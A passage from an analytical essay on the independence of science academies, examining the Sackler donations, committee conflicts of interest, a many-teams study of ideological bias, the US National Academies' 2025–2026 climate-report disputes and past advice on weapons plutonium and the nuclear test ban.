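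Randy Schekman, who chairs a study for the academies, told Zhang that their leaders had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration. If he is right, fear of the government affected how the academies behaved in public, which is a real loss of independence. But his account is not evidence that any committee softened a finding.

The pressure probably had more effect on which studies took place. In 2025 the academies spent 27 per cent less money from the National Science Foundation than in 2024, and 20 per cent less from NASA.

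The obvious remedy is to find other sources of income, though private donors have interests too. In 2023 the treasurer called for "vigorous efforts" to find other sources, and privately sponsored revenue grew by 24 per cent that year.

### The Sackler gifts

Between 2000 and 2017, members of the Sackler family gave the US academy about $19 million. Some of them owned and helped run Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, a painkiller that many people blame for the American opioid epidemic. About $5 million came from Jillian Sackler, whose husband had died years before the drug went on sale. The rest came from Raymond and Beverly Sackler and their foundation, starting in 2008. Their gifts included $10 million in 2015 to launch a research prize, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*.

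During those years the academies also advised the government on pain and opioids. The New York Times' *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (2023) examined two of their reports.

The first, in 2011, estimated that 100 million Americans, or 42 per cent of adults, had chronic pain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the figure at between 7 and 21 per cent, depending on severity, or roughly 17 to 50 million people. The 2011 estimate was very useful to drug companies that wanted doctors to prescribe more. In 2014 the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited it to explain why her agency had approved a potent new opioid.

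A group co-founded by Purdue's lobbyist had pushed for legislation requesting this report. After Congress passed it, the lobbyist called a meeting whose topics included "membership on I.O.M. Committee", the committee that would write the report. One committee member had earlier been president of a doctors' society while it received more than $900,000 from Purdue. Another ran a bioethics centre that received $934,770 from the company in the year the report came out. The report disclosed neither tie. When a doctor asked the academies to disclose the centre's funding, an official refused and told him that "the future is more important than the past".

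These ties are alarming and show that Purdue wanted influence, but they do not show that the company was responsible for the committee's figure of 100 million. A former head of the bioethics centre denied that donors dictated its work. The committee could also have reached that figure without Purdue's help by defining chronic pain broadly, since later estimates vary widely with how severe the pain must be to count.

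The case against the gifts themselves is even weaker. They paid for prizes and scientific meetings that had nothing to do with pain, and the second report went against the donors' interests. In 2016, months after the $10 million gift, the FDA asked the academies for new advice on opioids. Senator Ron Wyden objected that some of the proposed committee members had substantial ties to opioid makers, and the academies replaced four people before work began. The resulting report called for a "fundamental shift" in the country's approach to prescribing opioids. Two members, including the chairman, told The New York Times that they had not known about the Sackler money. Members who didn't know about the money could not have been returning a favour, although the officials who chose them might have been.

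Wyden's objection is the best example here of a safeguard that worked. The academies disclosed the proposed names early enough for an outsider to object, and the objection changed the committee. We don't know whether the original members would have written a worse report. The outsider was also a senator, which is a little worrying because an ordinary doctor had no success in 2011.

The academy's council froze the funds in 2019. The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) says that the organisation never used the money for an advisory study on opioids and that it listed the gifts openly in its treasurer's reports. Both points are relevant, but someone reading a report on pain would have no reason to look through the treasurer's reports.

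Many of the academies' members were unhappy with this answer. The Culture Newspaper's *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment* describes a letter in which 75 members, including eight Nobel laureates, asked why the organisation had failed for years to return or redirect the money. In April 2024 the academy asked a court in Washington for permission to remove the family's name from four funds, by then worth about $30 million. It wanted to merge them into one fund for evidence-based work on social crises, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024). A spokesman for Raymond Sackler's family said they would have agreed to this if anyone had asked.

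Tufts University published a review of how Purdue's money might have affected its teaching, and the World Health Organization withdrew two documents on opioid policy, but the US academies had held no public review of their own when the story broke in 2023. A review might establish who proposed the 2011 committee members with ties to Purdue and what the staff knew about those ties, though it could not establish what the committee would have written without them.

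### Committee members' interests

The academies' critics have found similar problems on other subjects. In 2016 a National Academies committee of 20 reported that it had found no good evidence that genetically engineered crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. For *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (2017), Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts scholar who studied conflicts of interest, and Tim Schwab looked for financial ties among the members, such as patents and research money from companies. Six of the 20 members had at least one, and the 2016 report disclosed none of them.

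The academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that it was unfair of their critics to substitute a different definition of a conflict. The dispute was largely about which definition to use. The academies generally count only current interests as conflicts, so a scientist who once accepted a company's grant can comply with the policy and still feel some loyalty to the company or hope for another grant.

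Krimsky and Schwab had the better case on disclosure. Readers might reasonably want to know that nearly a third of the report's authors had financial ties to the field, even if no tie was serious enough to exclude anyone. But they did not test whether the ties affected the report's conclusions. That would require comparing the report with reviews of the same evidence by scientists who had no such ties. Schwab's own background was also worth disclosing, since he had worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against these crops.

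The academies' current disclosure rules answer much of this complaint, since a reader of the pain report could have learned about the bioethics centre's funding from the report itself. But a minister who learns that six of 20 authors have industry ties still can't tell how far to discount their advice, and the same problem arises when authors disclose their values.

Financial rules also don't cover other motives for bias. The House Science Committee complained that a financial conflict can disqualify a candidate, whereas candidates need only disclose professional, political or legal conflicts. The academies have a practical reason for treating financial conflicts more strictly, because shares are easy to identify and sell, but candidates cannot divest themselves of their opinions.

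### One question, 71 teams

An experiment designed by Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke offers an unusually good way to study the effect of researchers' opinions. They gave 71 teams, with 158 researchers in all, the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. All the teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then analysed the data as they thought best.

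Researchers produced 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reached a different conclusion.

A positive result means that immigration raises support for social programmes, and a negative one means that it lowers support. The average result was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The gap of 0.033 between the two extremes is small, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences between the teams, above all in their academic disciplines. The larger gap is about enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of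 the adjusted results.

They adjusted for discipline because sociologists and political scientists learn different methods and may also differ in their politics, so a comparison that ignores discipline could mix up the effects of training and politics. But the size of the headline effect depends heavily on this adjustment. The standard error is 0.031, so the data are compatible with a gap anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.15.

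Most analyses found no statistically significant effect, whether the team favoured or opposed immigration. Among teams that favoured it, 5.9 per cent of results were significantly positive and 2.8 per cent were significantly negative. Among teams that opposed it, the figures were 3.7 and 11.9 per cent. If politics mattered, it mainly affected how often a team reported one of these unusual results.

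This pattern could arise without cheating, because each team chose how to analyze the data. A team could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number of people arriving each year, include all the available countries or only some, and choose which survey years to use. No single choice mattered much, but combinations of five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

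This is also why the two analyses of the experiment disagree. The original analysis compared teams after adjusting for their methods. Borjas and Breznau object that this hides the effect of politics, because politics may have influenced which methods the teams chose. It is like testing whether impatient drivers arrive sooner by comparing only drivers who took the same road.

They admit several weaknesses. Only nine teams opposed immigration, against 31 that favoured it. Nobody assigned political views at random, so something else about the teams could explain the gap. Some researchers may also have hidden their opposition to immigration from the organisers.

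Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, make a more damaging criticism. They reproduced the published numbers but argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 results from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. When they restored these results, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the original analysis.

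In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to correct the conclusions. In the original article, they had tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, by a fairly lenient standard. This is less reassuring if all the versions used the disputed coding. With so few teams on one side, four teams more or fewer can make a large difference.

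For now, the experiment is strong evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, but weak evidence that their politics explains why. The first finding is enough to concern an academy, because a committee that relies on one team's analysis of a disputed question may be relying on that team's habits, whatever their source. The committee can guard against this by asking several teams to analyse the data separately and publishing the whole range of results.

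### Whether reviewers can correct for opinions

Academies rely on outside reviewers to notice a bias that the committee shares, and the immigration experiment provides some evidence that reviewers can do this. Other participants rated each team's methods without knowing who had proposed them or what results they had produced. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, teams opposed to immigration 0.03 and teams in favour of it −0.33. Reviewers therefore seem to have preferred the moderate teams' methods. But they may only have preferred familiar methods, as Borjas and Breznau point out, and unfamiliar methods are sometimes better.

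Reviewers who can see a paper's conclusion judge its quality less impartially. Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment in which psychologists each assessed one of two versions of a paper about student activists, which differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a later Norwegian experiment, researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views, although the design was the same.

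Reviewers of an academy report see its conclusions, so their own opinions could influence their reviews in this way. An academy could reduce the risk by first sending them only the committee's methods and criteria for selecting studies, then sending the findings after they had commented. This would add some weeks to the process, and these experiments do not show how well it would work for a report that reviews hundreds of studies instead of one.

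### Who gets elected

If reviewers and committee members come from the same narrow group, even careful procedures may fail to catch the assumptions they share. Academies are open to this criticism because existing members choose new ones.

In *Gender gaps at the academies* (2023), David Card, Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues compared women's and men's chances of election to the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in psychology, mathematics and economics. In the 1960s and 1970s women were less likely to be elected than men with similar publications and citations. By the 1990s the chances were about equal, and in the last two decades women have been between three and 15 times more likely to be elected than comparable men. Women recently made up about 40 per cent of new members. Electors can therefore change their habits considerably within a generation,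 and they evidently consider more than publications. The study does not test whether any of this affected the academies' advice.

An academy can fill gaps in age or discipline by putting outsiders on its committees, as the US academy did for arms control. Political gaps are harder to fill, partly because academies do not ask candidates how they vote. In *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* (2022), Alexander Kaurov and colleagues used federal records to find that less than 10 per cent of scientists' political donations in recent years went to Republicans, whereas before 2000 the two parties' shares were more even. These figures cover scientists in general, not academy members, and donors are probably more partisan than non-donors.

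Still, suppose that one in ten of the experts available for a committee is conservative. If an academy chose 12 experts without regard to politics, it would have a 28 per cent chance of choosing no conservatives (0.9^12). Their absence would hardly affect an estimate of how often a valve fails, but it could matter a good deal when the committee decides which policies to compare or how much economic disruption is worth mentioning, because the members might not notice that an option was missing. Letting each side of a dispute add options would help with this too, without requiring any member to declare a party.

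## The dispute over the US National Academies' climate reports, 2025–2026

Academies find it hardest to dispel suspicion of their politics when the government has taken a side on the science. The US National Academies have been in this position since July 2025, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its own finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. Since then the academies have published two climate reports that leading Republicans call biased, and have removed another text from their website after President Trump threatened their funding.

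Critics and defenders of the academies often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions: whether the findings were correct, whether the academies followed the rules, and whether the choice to write about these subjects was political. Scientists can reach a correct conclusion without following the rules, and they can follow every rule in a study started for a political reason.

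### The greenhouse gas study

In 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting emissions from new vehicles. On 29 July 2025 it proposed to withdraw this "endangerment finding", relying heavily on a new report from the Department of Energy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen the report's five authors. All had expressed scepticism about the leading assessments of climate change, according to Clare Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

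On 7 August the academies announced a "fast-track" study of the evidence since 2009 on whether greenhouse gas emissions "are reasonably anticipated to endanger public health and welfare". No agency had asked for the study, so the academies paid for it from two of their own endowments. They wanted to publish before 22 September, when the EPA would stop accepting public comments on its proposal.

Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the 16-member committee. *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* (Harvey and Waldman, 2025) reports that the members included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow. One of the reviewers had led the federal weather and ocean agency during Trump's first term. The committee considered more than 200 public comments.

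The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) appeared on 17 September, 41 days after the announcement. It concludes that the EPA's 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now has even stronger evidence behind it. Its five supporting conclusions cover the causes of climate change and the harm it does, and none is a policy recommendation.

The report still favoured one side, because the EPA's power to regulate vehicle emissions depends on whether those emissions endanger people. The academies could reply that their advice was conditional, since Congress had chosen the condition and the committee only examined whether the facts met it. That is a good defence of most of the report, but it works less well for the word "endanger", which raises the same problem as "safe" in the question about the dam. The committee could have described the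 harms and their likelihood and left the EPA to decide whether they amounted to endangerment.

The EPA made the repeal final in February 2026.

### Whether its findings were correct

The academies' critics in Congress have hardly disputed the science. In their letters about the greenhouse gas report, they question its origin, funding and authors but identify no factual error. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist who contributed to the report, said there was "no disagreement about the overall conclusions", according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’*. He added that far larger groups of scientists had reached the same conclusions in earlier assessments.

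Five authors wrote a rival account for the Department of Energy. More than 85 scientists contributed to a line-by-line critique of it, and the American Meteorological Society said the five had picked data to support their findings. Judith Curry, one of the five, replied that policymakers need to see such disagreements and that enforcing "consensus" had hidden them.

Curry is right that a government should hear about serious disagreement, but the two reports differ less on the basic facts than the quarrel suggests. Zhang quotes the rival report's conclusion that warming "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", which could be true even if warming is harmful. Wright himself called climate change "a real physical phenomenon" but said it was nowhere near the world's greatest problem. How it ranks against other problems depends on priorities, over which academies have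 no special authority. The evidence strongly supports the academies on the narrower question of whether greenhouse gases cause harm.

### What the internal documents show

James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, began an inquiry two weeks before the report came out. The committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025) quotes him calling the study a "blatant partisan act". He pointed out that Congress had founded the academy to advise the government when asked, and suspected that the study's results were "predetermined".

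The academies gave Comer nearly 1,500 pages of documents, and he set out the most awkward ones in a letter of 28 August (Comer, 2026). On 31 July 2025 Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, had written to Carol Cicerone, a donor to one of the endowments, about paying for the study. McNutt told her that the EPA's position rested on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers" and warned that repeal "would mean the end to federal investment in CO2 reduction". Cicerone supported using the money for a report to the EPA on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction".

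A funding request of 7 August listed "the Courts" and Congress among the study's intended audiences. That day and the next, a fundraiser for Climate Crossroads, the academies' climate programme, told donors about the study. According to Comer, many of these donors worked for organisations that want to end the use of fossil fuels.

The list of audiences proves little, since advising Congress is part of the academies' job and judges often review environmental regulations. The exchange with Cicerone is more damaging. The academies say they avoid sponsors whom others may see as advocates for a policy, yet Cicerone, a donor, named the policy conclusion she expected, and the academies' president had already dismissed the other side as deniers. But the committee did not reach that conclusion; it found that emissions do harm and left open what the government should do about them.

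None of these documents shows that McNutt or a donor told the committee what to find. Comer says the academies had "predetermined the result" when they announced the study in August, because their press release called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote dates that press release to 17 September, the day the finished report came out. The phrase describes the committee's conclusion, so it cannot show that anyone had settled on that conclusion in August.

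### Whether the academies followed the rules

The funding request had promised a committee without members who had "publicly taken strong positions" that might look politically driven. Comer says that many members had made public statements in line with the report's findings, and that the academies did not disclose some members' current ties to organisations with a financial interest in the subject. The report did disclose two unavoidable financial conflicts. Comer also found that the academies had kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of "potential concerns of bias", then chosen her as a reviewer.

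The decision about Fung is easier to defend than it looks, because a reviewer can criticise a draft but cannot write its conclusions. A good set of reviewers also includes people who lean different ways, as this one apparently did. The complaint about undisclosed ties, if accurate, is more serious. But outsiders cannot easily check how the staff judged each candidate, because the academies have refused to hand over those assessments or the minutes of closed meetings. They say the documents are privileged and protected by the First Amendment.

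A congressional inquiry into private discussions is the kind of political pressure that closed meetings are meant to prevent. But the academies could answer most of the legitimate complaint by releasing the reasons for each decision about conflicts of interest while withholding the minutes.

In its letter of 17 April, the House Science Committee (2026) called the academies' exemption from the general law on federal advisers a loophole that lets private donors pay for reports that carry the authority of government advice. The separate duties that Congress gave the academies in 1997 seem not to have applied either, because no agency had commissioned this study. That left the academies' own rules as the main safeguard. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same disclosures for any report that an agency uses, whoever paid for it.

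The letter's best question is whether the study broke the academies' rule against work that "would be viewed as advocacy" for a policy. Many people were bound to see it that way, but if that were enough to forbid a study, a government could prevent scrutiny of any scientific claim by adopting it as policy. The rule makes more sense as a ban on studies in which the academies recommend a policy or have settled the answer beforehand.

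McNutt defended the academies by comparing the two reports. She told Harvey and Waldman that it was "a little ludicrous" to accuse the academies of a biased process, since Wright had chosen his authors alone and without public comment. The courts have supported her criticism of the Department of Energy. On the day the academies published, a federal judge, William Young, rejected the department's claim that its report was merely a literature review. He refused to stop the EPA from considering the report, but RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026) noted that he ruled against the department on 30 January 2026. The academies' process was far more open than the department's, but that does not make it neutral.

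### The climate chapter for judges

The academies were soon defending another text, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which judges consult when deciding whether a jury should hear an expert's testimony. The Federal Judicial Center, which supports research and education for the federal courts, has published the manual since 1994 and has produced it jointly with the academies since the third edition in 2011.

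The manual's fourth edition, published on 31 December 2025, was the first to include a chapter on climate science. Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the chapter, and both had ties to Columbia University. Plaintiffs in nearly two dozen lawsuits were trying to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage, so judges needed guidance and both sides had a stake in the chapter's contents.

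On 29 January, 27 state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw the chapter, and on 6 February it did. In the Montana Department of Justice's *Letter to National Academy of Sciences re Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026), 21 attorneys general asked the academies to do the same. They complained that Wentz had argued in a court brief for phasing out fossil fuels "as rapidly as possible", and that the chapter cited at least three researchers who had given expert testimony for the side suing the companies.

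That last complaint is weak, because lawyers naturally hire leading researchers and a chapter that ignored their work would be incomplete. The attorneys general had a better point about Michael Burger, who is thanked in the chapter for his comments. Burger represents Honolulu in its case against energy companies and is of counsel at the firm behind most of the climate lawsuits.

Pielke (2026), in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*, found that Burger's connection to the chapter went further. The chapter's authors state in a footnote that they adapted, and in some cases excerpted, the discussion of attribution research from their earlier publications, and they cite a 2020 law review article on which Burger was the lead author. Pielke used the AI model Claude to compare the texts and reports that identical or lightly reworded passages make up 41 to 48 per cent of the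 sections most relevant to climate lawsuits. He calls this ghost authorship, meaning that someone who did enough work to count as an author is not listed as one, and considers it sufficient reason to retract the chapter.

The label is debatable because the medical editors' standard that Pielke cites also requires an author to approve the final text and accept responsibility for it, and he does not show that Burger did either. The House Science Committee's statement that the chapter did not disclose Burger's identity is wrong, because the chapter cites his article and thanks him by name. But the conflict of interest remains. Suppose villagers below the dam sued its owner, and the judge's handbook on dams contained pages taken from an article by the villagers' lawyer. The owner would have good reason to object even if the engineering were flawless.

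Pielke also points to a scientific error in the chapter, which quotes the UN climate panel to support its claim that confidence in attributing extreme events has grown. The panel was actually describing confidence about "past and future changes in weather and climate extremes". The difference matters because the parties dispute how far a court can rely on attribution. One misquotation does not show that the rest of the chapter is wrong, but the reviewers should have caught it.

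The academies refused to remove the chapter. In a two-sentence reply, they said they had used the same procedures as for every other chapter, according to Briefly's *National Academies of Sciences says no to demands it remove climate info*. Wentz and Horton published a ten-page defence and rejected the claim that they had sided with the plaintiffs in the lawsuits. Hank Greely, who co-wrote the neuroscience chapter, called the removal "absurd" in Inside Climate News' *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual* (2026).

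Other defenders warned that if politicians can decide which established sciences judges may read about, they could target any discipline next. This is a strong objection to letting attorneys general edit the manual, especially when some of their states are trying to stop the lawsuits, but a weaker reason for keeping this version of the chapter. The Center and the academies could have commissioned a new chapter from authors with no part in climate litigation, and left the old one available with a note about Burger until the new one was ready.

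### The threat to funding

Republicans then turned from the text to the academies' funding. In March another group of Republican attorneys general asked the administration to revoke federal grants to both institutions. In May, House Republicans asked the administration to investigate whether to debar the academies, which would cut them off from all federal funding. On 19 July President Trump called the manual "fraudulent, biased, and misleading", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Lashes Out at National Academies of Sciences Over Climate Guide*. He said he was ordering officials in charge of contracts and grants to examine the academies' funding.

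On 7 August the academies changed course. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review and said that the chapter would stay off the website until the review was over. The review would be about the academy's procedures, "not about the validity of climate science". A spokesperson told Clark that it should finish by the fall, but the academy announced only on 15 October that it had begun.

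Good reasons for a review had existed since March, when Pielke published his comparison, but the academies announced theirs in August, 19 days after the US president threatened their funding. By then they also had a new president, the biologist Neil Shubin, who may have seen things differently from McNutt. Outsiders cannot know how much each of these factors influenced the decision. If the academies had ordered a review in March, they could have said that they were responding to evidence, but this explanation was much harder to believe in August.

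Removing the chapter during the review made matters worse. A notice like the one in the Royal Society's divided book on risk would have warned judges about the dispute without suggesting that the academies had already conceded it. Removing the chapter also failed to satisfy the academies' critics. Three weeks later, Comer wrote that he expected the review to be a "performative whitewashing".

### The report on extreme weather

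The academies had published their other disputed report on 16 July, three days before Trump's post. It reviews attribution science, which estimates how much climate change has altered the likelihood or severity of a particular event. Suppose warming has raised the yearly chance of a heatwave of a given strength from 1 to 4 per cent. The heatwave is now four times as likely, so warming accounts for three-quarters of the present risk (1 − 1/4). Before ordering a company to pay for the damage, a court would still have to decide whether raising a risk counts as causing the harm, and how much of the warming to attribute to that company.

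The study updated a 2016 report and, unlike the greenhouse gas study, was not a hurried response to a government proposal. Its committee first met in November 2024. According to Politico's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026), the finished report deals mostly with technical methods. It acknowledges that people use the science in lawsuits and climate policy but makes no recommendations about that use.

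Pielke had accused the academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation" on the day of the committee's first meeting. The committee had not yet written anything, so the charge could only be about the study's purpose and the people involved. The House Science Committee gave details in its letter of 21 April 2026. One member of the study committee did research for a group whose studies often appear in climate lawsuits, and had taken part in a training programme for judges sponsored by a Columbia centre that supports such cases. Another had received speaking awards for teaching judges about climate science. The study's sponsors included the Bezos Earth Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation, which the letter describes as having progressive environmental leanings. Only four of 36 meetings had been open to the public.

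The academies' committees normally deliberate in private, so the number of closed meetings is less suspicious than it sounds. The sponsors and the training programmes are a better reason for concern. A scientist who teaches judges may only be explaining the science, but readers should know who organised the course and what else the organisers do. The committee's membership also matters more than it would in a study of ocean chemistry, because this report could influence which evidence courts admit.

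Jim Hurrell, the atmospheric scientist who chaired the committee, told Politico that its members ignored the criticism and were "focused on the statement of task". He also denied that scientists had invented attribution for use in court, and said they were trying to understand climate change and its effects. The attorneys general quote Friederike Otto, a prominent researcher, as saying that event attribution was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". Hurrell and Otto may each be right about different scientists, and either way a method can be sound even if its inventor hoped lawyers would use it.

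Comer quotes the passage most open to the charge of advocacy, which describes attribution as "potentially relevant to several legal issues commonly raised in climate change litigation", including causation and foreseeability. The statement is true and favours neither side, since a company could also use attribution research in its defence when a study finds that warming had little effect on an event. But a scientific committee did not need the statement to explain the methods, and could have left the point to lawyers without weakening the report.

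Legal scholars disagree about how much the report will matter. Douglas Kysar of Yale thinks it mainly underlines the rigour of existing findings. Patrick Parenteau, who has given free advice to a law firm working on climate cases, expects it to help such evidence reach juries, because the academies have "no dog in the fight". The companies' main hope was a Supreme Court case brought by the oil company Suncor against Boulder, Colorado, over whether federal law blocks such suits in state courts. That question does not depend on the science. Politico expected a decision in 2027.

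On the day the report appeared, the House Science Committee (2026) complained that the academies were using broad claims of privilege to withhold information, and threatened to use its powers to obtain that information. Inside Climate News found in campaign finance records that the three Republicans leading this inquiry have together received nearly $550,000 from the oil and gas industry. The donations don't mean their complaints about the academies are wrong, but if a speaking award is enough reason to doubt a scientist, these donations are at least as strong a reason to doubt the politicians.

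### Whether the choice to act was political

The greenhouse gas study was political in the sense that McNutt wanted it to influence a government decision and timed it to do so. Most useful advice is political in that sense, since a report that arrives after the decision helps nobody. The academy's charter requires it to report "whenever called upon" by the government, but this does not forbid it to raise other questions itself. Congress has let it accept private gifts for scientific investigations since 1884. The academies also pointed out that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider their input. Gottstein valued academies partly because they could speak without being asked, and the case for doing so is strong when an agency relies on five authors picked by a minister.

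Silence from the academies would also have had political effects. When the Max Planck Society declined to assess Reagan's missile defence plan, politicians turned to scientists who had already taken sides. If the academies had said nothing in 2025, criticism of the Department of Energy's report would have come mainly from environmental groups and individual scientists, whom the EPA could more easily have dismissed as opponents.

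The objection to McNutt's conduct is that she did not keep the decision to start a study separate from her opinion of the people it might contradict. She could have told the donor only that the EPA was reconsidering a scientific finding and that the evidence needed a fresh review. A standing rule would help more than careful emails would. The academies could promise to review the evidence whenever an agency proposes to reverse a major scientific finding, regardless of the party in power or the direction of the change. A future administration that wanted to tighten a regulation on thin evidence would then face the same scrutiny, and the academies' president would not have to decide whether a given government deserved it.

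Such a rule might persuade people who have not taken a side, but it would not satisfy a government that dislikes the answer. If an academy needed every party's agreement to be seen as neutral, any party could take away that reputation by making an accusation. A fairer test is whether an academy has given neutral observers good reason to doubt it. The National Academies have given them little reason for doubt in the greenhouse gas findings, but quite a lot in the choice of authors for the judges' chapter.

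## The record of academy advice on nuclear weapons and an epidemic

A government can fully trust an academy and still not act on its advice, so the case for academies also depends on results. Arms control is the natural place to look for them because Gottstein took his model from CISAC, the US academy's arms control committee. The American academies have studied surplus plutonium, a ban on nuclear tests and the effects of nuclear war. A British academy's report on the first winter of Covid-19 is a useful contrast because the academy had weeks instead of years to produce it.

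### Surplus plutonium

In March 1992 CISAC held talks with a group from the Russian Academy of Sciences, and later described them to General Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser. Both countries were about to retire thousands of nuclear weapons. Scowcroft asked the committee for a full study of options for managing and disposing of the plutonium in those weapons, and the Clinton administration confirmed the request in January 1993. The private talks led directly to a request for advice, which supports the view that they were useful preparation.

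In the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), CISAC estimated that at least 50 tonnes of plutonium would become surplus on each side. It feared that somebody might steal the material or that either country might put it back into weapons.

To compare the options, the committee proposed a "spent fuel standard", under which the surplus plutonium would become roughly as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from the world's power stations. That fuel already held much more plutonium, but its radioactivity makes the plutonium difficult to extract. Any surplus that stayed easier to recover would remain a special danger. Making it much harder to recover would cost a great deal and achieve little unless governments did the same with the civilian stock.

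| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Store it indefinitely | Avoids the risks of processing and transport | Leaves it readily usable, and safe only while political arrangements last |
| Use it as reactor fuel | Several countries already used such fuel | Controversial in the United States, with more handling and a net cost |
| Mix it into glass with radioactive waste | Easier to guard during processing, and probably easier to license in the United States | More technical questions, and Russian officials had rejected it |
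| Bury it in very deep boreholes | Fairly cheap, and extremely hard for outsiders to reach | Less studied, and the country that owned the site could recover it |
| Eliminate almost all of it | Removes nearly all the remaining risk | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars if applied to the world's whole stock, over many decades |

The standard is a judgement about how safe is safe enough, like the one per cent chance of a flood in London. But the committee explained its reasons, so a reader who disagreed could see what to change.

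The committee also put security first, treated cost as secondary and gave little weight to the plutonium's value as fuel. The Russian government considered the material a valuable asset and strongly preferred to use it. The advice was therefore not neutral between the United States and Russia, though it favoured neither American party.

Scowcroft had asked about options, but the committee also made recommendations. It wanted Washington to negotiate an agreement with Moscow under which both would declare their stocks, stop producing material for weapons and let inspectors monitor storage. It was more cautious about disposal. It preferred reactor fuel and glass, thought boreholes might prove as good, and wrote that nobody could choose confidently among the three without further research. It made no recommendation on a proposed American storage site because nobody had fully compared it with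 the alternatives.

The formal sponsor was the Department of Energy, which managed the plutonium and had an interest in the answer. The committee's membership partly made up for this. It included a former director of a weapons laboratory, a retired general, a retired admiral and the president of the Arms Control Association, and every member who took part endorsed the report. Because such different people agreed, officials could not easily dismiss the conclusion as the view of one camp.

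At first the government did much of what the committee wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) wrote that the government had "heeded" the academy's call by declaring around 50 tonnes of plutonium surplus and starting a large disposal programme. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes. The Department of Energy planned to turn some of the American share into reactor fuel and immobilise the rest with radioactive waste, essentially the committee's two preferred methods.

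The programme then went badly wrong. The Bush administration dropped immobilisation in 2002. By 2018 the department expected the fuel route to cost almost $50 billion more to complete, and that year it cancelled an unfinished fuel factory in South Carolina. It decided instead to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico. President Putin had complained that the Americans could recover plutonium treated in this way, and Russia had suspended the agreement in October 2016. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to halt most of the dilution work and offer the plutonium to industry as fuel. Russia withdrew from the agreement that October.

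The National Academies had foreseen part of the quarrel. Their follow-up study, *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*, listed as a separate risk that arms control could suffer if other countries merely believed a nuclear power was keeping its surplus plutonium in usable form.

The committee was much less successful on cost. In 1994 it expected the subsidy for turning 50 tonnes into spent fuel to be between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars. The later figure of $50 billion is not strictly comparable, since it reflects years of poor management and a factory the committee did not design. Even so, the gap is very large, and cost is a matter of fact on which governments expect an academy to be reliable. Officials who had expected to pay the later figure might have chosen burial from the start.

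### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Many opponents objected on technical grounds, doubting that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing them or that anyone would notice if another country cheated.

General John Shalikashvili, who was advising President Clinton on the treaty, asked the academy to examine these technical questions. In its 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the academy's committee concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests if it paid for the necessary staff and facilities, and that monitoring could detect all but very small explosions. The Obama administration, which hoped to revive the treaty, asked for an update. In 2012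 a new committee found that the country was better able to maintain its weapons without tests and to detect explosions than it had been ten years earlier.

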